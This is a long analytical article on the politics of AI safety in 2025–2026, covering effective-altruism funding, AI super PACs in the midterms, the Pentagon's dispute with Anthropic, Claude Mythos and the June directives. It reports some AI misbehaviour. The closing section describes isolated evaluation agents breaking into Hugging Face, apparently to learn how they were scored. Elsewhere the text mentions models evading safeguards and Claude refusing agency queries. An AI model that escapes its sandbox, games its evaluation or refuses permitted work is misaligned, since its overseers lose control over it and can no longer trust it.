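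Weiss-Blatt has found better evidence of coordinated messaging. The Center for Humane Technology, whose cofounder Tristan Harris appears in the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*, received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) quotes the grant's stated purpose, which included "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk community". The film presents Harris as between the pessimists and the optimists, and viewers should have been told about the grant. But Weiss-Blatt also reported that Stop AI, a protest group with some of the most alarming slogans, had no such backing and ran on volunteers.

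### Shared funders and lobbyists

Many of the groups do share a funder. Tallinn's fund recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025, most of them for work on AI, and Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants that year. A journalist who quotes three of these groups may therefore be relying on sources who are all funded by the same donor.

Groups that share a funder do not necessarily take orders from it, though. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks believed. Weiss-Blatt's list includes university laboratories and blogs as well as lobbyists, so its length is a poor measure of lobbying. Grantees also sometimes work with the industry. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in Redwood Research to help investigate, though Redwood is funded by a Coefficient Giving grant of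 about $36 million, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

The fairest comparison would be between the safety groups' registered lobbying and the companies'. Registered lobbying excludes research, fellowships and most publicity. Meta reported about $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024, more than all the governance money the genealogy counted for 2023, including research. But Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, and OpenAI reported less than $2 million, so the specialised AI companies were not yet outspending everyone.

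AI companies and their investors were preparing to spend much more. In August 2025 the industry launched a $100 million super PAC, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. If $1 billion of mostly research grants over ten years counts as an "industrial complex", the companies' side is a larger one.

### Did the money cause the distrust?

Sacks's main evidence was that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He cited the same figures at Davos in January 2026. In *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, Bove (2026) traced them to Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

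China and the United States differ in far more than philanthropy. China has grown much richer within living memory, largely through new technology, and its government controls the press. Stanford's report also gave figures of 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands, neither of which was a main target of AI safety donors. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in the United States. Greece and Brazil were close behind. American campaigns may have had some effect abroad, but they are unlikely to have worked as well in Italy as at home.

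Pew's earlier American polls are a better test of timing. The share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in late 2022, although Open Philanthropy had already put $260 million into AI risk by October 2022. The share then jumped to 52% by August 2023.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the pause letter in March 2023, so this jump in concern could reflect experience of the technology, warnings about it, or both. A defender of Sacks could say that the donors had paid for the experts whom reporters called as interest in AI grew. That funding probably had some effect on coverage, but it doesn't explain why more than a third of Americans were worried before most of them had heard such an expert.

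The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. This is the most damaging evidence against Sacks, because if effective altruists had bought public opinion, the public should share their main worry, existential risk. Weiss-Blatt agrees that the message failed. A summary of her newsletter in Reletter's *AI PANIC* mentions years of "human extinction" narratives that "failed to resonate" with the public.

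Sacks could answer that warnings about jobs were part of the same operation, as he had told Republicans earlier in the year. Amodei did warn that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. But people worry about being replaced without prompting from philanthropists, and labour unions and conservative politicians were raising the subject on their own. If Sacks attributes every worry to the same donors, it is hard to see what evidence could prove him wrong.

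### Subpoenas, journalists and Sacks's own interests

During Musk's lawsuit, and before Sacks's November post, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was by then Encode's general counsel, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home. OpenAI was requesting his private messages about SB 53, among other things.

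OpenAI explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that the company wanted to know whether he was funding or directing its critics. That was a reasonable question to ask a group that had entered the case, but messages about a California bill had little to do with it. OpenAI suspected Musk, who has his own AI company and had been a Trump ally, whereas Sacks blamed another billionaire, Moskovitz.

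Critics also targeted funded journalism. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, Dossier's hostile account of the Tarbell Center, calculated that the centre, which supports reporting on AI, paid journalists an average of more than $7,600 per article and up to $20,000 for some. Dossier called this a "fear factory". Investigative reporting is expensive, so the price alone proves little. The more serious worry is that the donor chooses the subject, as with congressional fellows. Readers can take that into account only if newsrooms disclose who paid.

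Sacks also had a financial interest in AI. Gizmodo mocked him for worrying about everyone's regulatory capture but his own, since he had made much of his fortune investing in technology and served only as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows outside work. He had sold some of his investments in cryptocurrency and AI, but the White House gave him ethics waivers in 2025 so that he could advise on both industries while he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept others. The waivers made his position lawful, but he was poorly placed to dismiss his opponents because of their money when he might profit from light regulation himself. By April 2026 he had left the post and launched an AI super PAC.

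Open Philanthropy did not dispute the $1 billion figure in its reply to Fortune. A spokesperson said that technology had "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI could speed up science and economic growth, but that it also posed "unprecedented risks". The foundation described its work as nonpartisan. About ten days later it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, which it attributed to working with more donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has since admitted that the name "effective altruism" has "a lot of baggage at this point", though he defended the idea behind it.

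Sacks's campaign came too late to set the administration's course, because Trump had revoked Biden's order in January and published his Action Plan in July. It may have made compromise harder afterwards. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy works on fairness and accountability, told the Inquirer that spending by both sides, including the industry, had polarised the field. She said policymakers now saw AI safety as something "to lean into" or to push back against, and that civil rights were getting less attention than they needed.

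## Super PACs in the 2026 elections

Three months before Sacks attacked the safety movement's donors, investors in AI launched a political network. They used super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Safety advocates then built a rival network. By November 2026, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 races for Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors paid consultants to find attacks that work, so the consultants' choice of attacks shows whether they thought EA's reputation mattered to voters.

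### Leading the Future

The investors' network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It wanted light regulation and a single federal rulebook that would override state AI laws. Trump had published his AI Action Plan a month before the launch, so the network did not cause the main changes in policy.

Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave Leading the Future a combined $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Leading the Future advertised totals of up to $140 million, which included money donors had only promised.

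The main committee passed most of its money to other groups. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, found that the committee had paid out about $52 million by early November, including $20 million to Think Big, which appeals to Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which appeals to Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to preempt state AI laws, according to *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's Money* (Common Dreams).

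The organisers modelled their super PAC on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, and shared a strategist with it. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a sceptic of cryptocurrency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. A PAC using this method spends heavily against one prominent opponent and helps friendly candidates in both parties. If other legislators fear being targeted too, they drop bills that the industry dislikes, and the PAC never has to spend against them.

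### Public First

Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First a few months later. Carson told the Los Angeles Times that Leading the Future was "the forcing function".

Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists Public First's priorities, including more openness from AI companies, export controls on chips and rules for the most serious risks. The group also opposed preemption of state laws unless Congress passed a strong federal standard. Leading the Future said it wanted some safeguards too, particularly for children, so the networks disagreed mainly about state laws.

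Public First has a super PAC for each party, a bipartisan one, and a nonprofit called Public First Action that funds them. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said the nonprofit could not use either gift to influence a candidate's election.

Anthropic's February gift could not be used to influence elections, though many reporters had assumed it could. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when a journalist asked about it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Transformer thought the reporters' mistake had probably helped Public First, because politicians who believed that Anthropic would pay for campaign ads had less reason to fear Leading the Future.

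### The New York primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a computer scientist in the New York State Assembly, as its example. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a transparency law for developers of advanced AI that resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, a safely Democratic part of Manhattan where the June 2026 Democratic primary would effectively decide the election. He wanted independent safety tests for the most advanced models and emergency plans, possibly including a way to shut AI systems down.

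Think Big's ads against Bores were mostly about immigration. He had worked for Palantir, which has contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out Trump's deportations. Voters received mailings and text messages that read "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores answered that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, had cofounded the company and supported Trump's border policy.

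Published accounts of the ads mention no attack on effective altruism (EA). Leading the Future criticised Bores for the help he got from rival PACs, and its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned of "extreme ideological gatekeepers", which may have been a reference to EA. But the consultants, who had $8 million to spend on damaging Bores among Manhattan Democrats, focused the ads on ICE. That choice is consistent with the Rethink Priorities surveys, which found that very few Americans knew what EA was, but it doesn't show what members of Congress thought of EA.

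The networks avoided the subject of AI in other races too. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the ad praised technology investment to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI. Think Big, funded by the same donors, told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". Koltai found that Public First's PACs also ran ads for Trump's supporters and for his opponents, depending on the audience, without mentioning AI.

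Outside groups spent these sums on the New York race:

| Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $8 million | Against Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | At least $10 million | For Micah Lasher |
| Public First | $13–15 million | For Bores |
| You Can Push Back, funded by cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | $3.3 million | For Bores |
| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and people with EA ties | $2.5 million | For Bores |

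Most of these figures come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, which put Public First's share at just over $13 million, though later reports put it at about $15 million. The AI groups spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. With Bloomberg's money included, outside spending on the two sides was nearly even.

Lasher, another Assembly member, won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%.

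### Why Bores lost

Local reporters explained the result mainly by Lasher's connections. He had been Hochul's director of policy and had worked for Jerry Nadler, who had held the seat for 34 years and wanted Lasher to succeed him. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* describes a contest between the West Side, which Lasher represented, and the East Side, which Bores represented. Lasher promised to restore confidence in the Democratic Party, while Bores concentrated on AI companies. Zohran Mamdani, the city's mayor, could have complicated the race but stayed out of it, as Strauss (2026) reported in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*.

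Hochul had signed Bores's law six months before she appeared at the victory party of his opponent, Lasher. She had close ties to Lasher, so her endorsement of him was probably not a judgement on AI safety.

Lasher may prove no less troublesome to Leading the Future as a congressman. He supported a national moratorium on building data centres and limits on the government's use of AI. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

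The polls don't show much effect from either side's money. An April poll had Bores nine points behind. By May every poll had the gap at four points or less, and some put him ahead. He then lost by about four points, although much of the money supporting him arrived near the end. The prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by making him nationally known, but he also campaigned for months, and the money on his side grew.

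Leading the Future did not claim credit for the defeat. Its strategist Josh Vlasto issued a general statement about a national framework for AI.

### November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that anger about data centres had helped them in important races. Both networks still claimed successes. This table mostly uses figures from a syndicated report in NDTV Profit:

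| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Winners it supported | Jared Moskowitz, Jimmy Panetta, Ben McAdams | Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel, Valerie Foushee |
| Losers it supported | Darline Graham, Laurie Buckhout, Aaron Flint | Alex Bores and several Republicans |

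Two of Leading the Future's races, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate race in Mississippi, were still too close to call at the time of that count, so its final total could be higher. The two spending figures add up to more than $79 million, probably because they include state races and advertising that did not ask people to vote for anyone.

Leading the Future's better record mostly reflects the seats it chose. It spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign finance records for The Intercept, found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much backing favourites can raise a PAC's win rate. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite,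 but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

When Leading the Future took a risk, it usually lost. American Mission and a closely linked PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Democrat Annie Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. American Mission also spent over $500,000 each on Buckhout in North Carolina and Flint in Montana, and both lost. But most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network had supported them, so the swing to the Democrats probably explains more of the results than either network's money.

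Public First backed winners who matter more for AI policy. Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Rutinel helped write Colorado's AI law. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. He won despite his sponsors' well-publicised EA ties, although San Francisco is a friendly place for a Democrat to do so.

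### What the exit polls measured

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote.

The question behind the 56% figure combined AI and data centres, so someone who fears higher electricity bills from a nearby data centre gives the same answer as someone who fears losing control of a superintelligence. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day, which suggests that the local issue accounted for much of the 56%. Voters can also call AI a major factor and still vote for their usual party. In July, after many of the primaries, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

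Some winners talked about catastrophe. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat, complained in his victory speech that "tech titans" were building bunkers while warning of human extinction. He used the warning as a reason to distrust their companies, an argument closer to those of critics on the left than to those of effective altruists.

### Donors pull back

Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. According to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026), The New York Times reported in September 2026 that he had backed out, and he called the PAC a "distraction" at OpenAI. OpenAI employees had been angry about the campaign against Bores. In messages obtained by Semafor and summarised by the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), they warned that the PAC was hurting the company's reputation and could drive talented staff to Anthropic.

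Some reports say that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. That total includes $25 million for Trump's super PAC, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*.

In October, Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, said through a spokesperson that he would not give to it again. Conway, an investor, had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

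The Bores race led donors who supported AI regulation to give more. A week after the primary, Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days, bringing its total to more than $80 million. Its organisers told Axios that the surge was a response to industry attacks on candidates who favoured regulation (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

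### Persuading voters or frightening legislators

Leading the Future preferred primaries, where it thought money did more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. That is sensible, because primary voters can't choose by party. For example, the network spent over $1 million on Melissa Bean, who won a Democratic primary in Illinois. But cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups supported her too, so it's hard to tell how much the AI money helped.

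Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the tech industry, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation. Intimidation could work even if the super PAC's ads changed few votes, as long as legislators thought they might be targeted next.

There is little evidence that the threat of super PAC spending deterred legislators. In February 2026 Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were "scared" of another Fairshake. His job involves talking to congressional offices, so he may well be right, but he named nobody who had dropped a bill or changed a vote. A legislator who quietly decides against writing a bill leaves no record, so deterrence could be common but hard to detect.

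The politicians whose reactions are known mostly didn't back down. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won in June, as Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Byron Donalds accepted Leading the Future's help, in the form of more than $2 million in ads, in his campaign for governor of Florida, then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. But these examples include only politicians who chose to speak up, and leave out any who were frightened into silence.

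By November, legislators had more reason to fear voters. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expected members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of public opinion than of the industry's money. Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, had also lost its best example of what such spending could achieve. Its network and allies spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. White argues that these PACs get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them, so their losses should reduce that power.

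Leading the Future may still benefit from access to the politicians it supported. Panetta, a California Democrat who benefited from nearly $600,000 of its spending, spoke after the election about preserving "American innovation and competitiveness". But McAdams, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

Hunt pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block a bill. This helps Leading the Future stop federal regulation, but its main goal, a federal law that overrides state AI laws, needs the same 60 votes. Until Congress passes such a law, states can keep passing laws like the RAISE Act.

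### Whose money was behind Public First?

Opponents of Public First have more evidence for calling it a front for Anthropic than for calling it a front for effective altruists. Anthropic supplied about half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News, and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

The ban on using Anthropic's gifts in elections is a limited defence, because the gifts could still increase the group's campaign spending. A nonprofit of this kind has to keep its political activity below roughly half of its spending, so each dollar of Anthropic's that it spends on public education allows it to spend about another dollar, from other donors, on elections.

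Anthropic has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated, but laws such as the RAISE Act would apply to it as well as to OpenAI. Its support for them could reflect sincere concern, a belief that it could comply more easily than its rivals, or both.

The share of the money that came from effective altruists is harder to measure. The clearest example of EA-linked funding is DREAM NYC, whose only donor in 2025 was an Anthropic researcher. Its $2.5 million was about an eighth of what pro-safety PACs spent on Bores. Public First Action passed about $24 million to its own super PACs without naming the original donors. Carson said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had contributed, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Some of them may be effective altruists, but we can't tell that from where they work.

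In the New York race, the corporate label seems to have hurt Bores more than the EA label. Lasher talked about two AI companies, not about EA. A reader who commented on Transformer's account of the race thought that Bores would have had more credibility without "millions from Anthropic". When the administration attacked EA that September, it could point to a network with undisclosed donors. Public First's secrecy about its donors is easy to criticize because the group asks AI companies to be more open with the public.

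## The Pentagon, Anthropic and Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

In February 2026, the month it first donated to Public First, Anthropic was arguing with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) over what the military could do with its AI model, Claude. The administration responded by trying to bar Anthropic from all federal business, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mentioned effective altruism in the announcement. By early June, Trump had ordered a voluntary government review of new AI models, largely because of what another Anthropic model could do.

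### The contract

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

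In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

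The Pentagon's worry was also reasonable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to the company's limits. Commanders would not want to depend on a phone call to a software company. But the department had worked under similar limits for two years without calling those limits a security risk.

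On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the department's terms. If he refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Michael then called him "a liar" with "a God-complex" on social media, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

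### Hegseth's statement

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that the company had cloaked itself in the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to "strong-arm" the military. He told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

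EA was probably not the reason. Trump's post called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and didn't mention EA. Many people who have never heard of the movement also support limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Most importantly, Anthropic's ties to EA were public long before July 2025 and did not stop Hegseth's department from hiring the company. Hegseth raised them after the company had publicly refused him.

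*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hegseth's phrase alongside officials' attacks on EA in September 2026. Hegseth wrote it seven months earlier, in an argument about a contract rather than AI regulation.

National Review, a conservative magazine, claimed that the Pentagon's new deal with OpenAI included the same safeguards the department had refused to accept from Anthropic. If so, the department objected more to the company than to its terms. But Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", so the two sets of terms may have differed in important ways. He blamed the administration's hostility on Anthropic's failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation and its refusal to give up the two limits.

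### Stated and actual reasons

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. One, known as Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

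Lin heard the challenge under Section 3252, along with Anthropic's complaints about Trump's and Hegseth's posts. On 26 March she temporarily blocked the measures and wrote that the stated reasons appeared "pretextual" and that the "real motive was unlawful retaliation", according to Breaking Defense (2026). In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then she had the government's internal records, where the only justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael.

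| Reason in Michael's memo | What Lin found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | It cannot reach a model that the department has installed, and the government stopped relying on this claim |
| Anthropic could hide flaws in a new version | Many suppliers could try this; the department tests each new model and controls when to install it |
| Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations | The records showed no restrictions beyond its usage terms; Michael later cited the December remark about exceptions |
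| Anthropic had become "hostile" in the press | The Constitution protects public criticism of the government |

The timing also weakened the government's case. Michael's memo was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, and the department had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before then. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". He was unlikely to have pursued a deal if he really feared sabotage by Anthropic.

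The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this because the private negotiations had been respectful, and officials raised a supply chain risk only after the dispute reached the newspapers. She concluded that they wanted to make a public example of a critic. The department remained free to stop buying from Anthropic, but the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban its contractors from all dealings with the company.

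Thayer (2026) criticized the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why Trump also told civilian agencies such as the Treasury to stop using Claude.

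In Lin's account, national security was the excuse and anger at public criticism was the motive. Her finding is direct evidence of a pretext, but not quite the one described by the pretext view of the policy turn. She treated Hegseth's words about effective altruism as a sign that he was punishing the company for its rhetoric and ideology, and did not examine whether he distrusted the movement itself.

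### The appeals court

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the challenge under FASCSA, took a different view, and on 8 April three judges declined to suspend that designation. In their order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they described a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for the designation. According to MeriTalk, they also found that the company had not shown that the dispute was chilling its speech while the case went on.

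On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers risks from "any person", and the majority decided that the supplier need not intend harm. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on two incidents, one in which Claude turned down queries from an agency's researchers and another in which the company said a possible military operation would break its terms. They thought it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during a battle. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA required malicious intent.

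The majority also found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had no connection to the company's public advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

The two courts therefore disagree about why the government acted, though they were judging somewhat different things. Lin also considered the posts of 27 February and the much wider bans they announced. Her explanation fits those bans better, because a refused contract term is a reason to end the contract, not to forbid a caterer at an army base from using Claude. The appeals court's explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. EA did not cause the designation on either account. Hegseth's dislike of the movement may still have made him harsher, but neither court had to decide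 whether it did.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling by mid-November. Lin's permanent injunction still blocked the other designation, but the Pentagon could use FASCSA to keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

### Mythos

On 7 April, while both cases were under way, Anthropic announced that it would give selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It withheld the model from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws that attackers could use it to break into important systems. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April, and according to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting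 to use the model.

The White House soon wanted tighter limits on Mythos than Anthropic did. According to Platformer, the White House opposed the company's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120 on security grounds. It also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve government customers as well, though Anthropic denied this.

In May officials began to discuss checking new models before their release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes several plans, including an executive order to create a group of officials and technology executives that would design a review process. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. The Commerce Department also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. The White House was writing guidance to help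 agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and use Anthropic's new models.

### The June directives

Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. A national security memorandum followed on 6 June, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). Zvi's *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum* quotes much of the memorandum.

| Directive | What it requires or authorises | What it leaves to choice |
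|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | The NSA decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" and sets up a way to review them before release; the order also calls for a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws | Developers decide whether to submit their models |
| Memorandum, 6 June | National security agencies test the AI they use, make sure no supplier can disable or change it without approval, and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy | Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, with no stated limit on renewing them |

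The order revived the idea behind Biden's testing rules but made testing voluntary. A company that expects its model to fail can decline the test, though it would risk embarrassment if the model later caused damage.

The memorandum took the Pentagon's side in its dispute with Anthropic. Its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens resembles one of Anthropic's two limits but is much weaker, because it does not address Amodei's complaint that the law itself allowed too much. Zvi read the contract rules as a permanent ban on Anthropic at the Pentagon, subject to waivers. Others he quotes praised the memorandum, including Dean Ball, the SB 1047 critic who had advised the White House.

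The reasons given in these texts are practical. The memorandum's stated aims include protecting "American warfighters" and adopting AI faster, and the order's clearinghouse is meant to repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Klare writes that the administration was also influenced by evidence of AI models getting around their safeguards and by the quarrel with Anthropic over who sets the rules. Officials did not credit the safety movement and had no political reason to.

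### Did a demonstration succeed where arguments had failed?

Trump, who had scrapped Biden's rules on his first day in office, brought back a voluntary version 16 months later, although no election had intervened and EA's reputation had not improved. The warning about Mythos came from Anthropic, which Trump and Hegseth had denounced less than six weeks before. Officials did not have to trust the company, because the NSA could run the model and see what it found. By May, Axios reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities, so evidence of the danger no longer depended on one company's claims.

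Some of the change may have begun earlier. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told The New York Times in February that the "political winds" had shifted in his favor, mostly because AI was becoming more capable. He had an interest in saying so, and the administration's actions that month suggested the opposite.

Mythos also demonstrated a cybersecurity risk, which the administration had never dismissed, since the Commerce Department had kept cybersecurity among its AI testers' priorities in 2025. Officials had to accept that the risk had arrived sooner than they expected, but not that AI might escape human control. The published accounts of the June directives do not suggest that officials came to believe this because of Mythos, although Klare's mention of models evading their safeguards comes close to suggesting it.

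The advocates' earlier arguments still had some effect. The Commerce office that handled the May testing agreements was the renamed AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up when the danger was still mostly a prediction. Without that office, the government would have had to find qualified testers after the models had arrived.

Companies still have to decide whether to hand their models over. Critics quoted by Platformer feared that the administration would use a review process to punish models it considered "woke" or to extract favours. Lin's ruling gives that fear some support, because she found that officials had already used a security power to punish a company for criticising them.

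## The administration's campaign against effective altruism, September 2026

The June directives had brought the administration closer to safety advocates on testing, though it spoke no more favorably of them. In September, employees of the leading AI companies said publicly that the technology they were building might kill everyone. Trump called the danger a hoax, and officials said effective altruism was the ideology behind the warnings.

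### A break-in and a resignation

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

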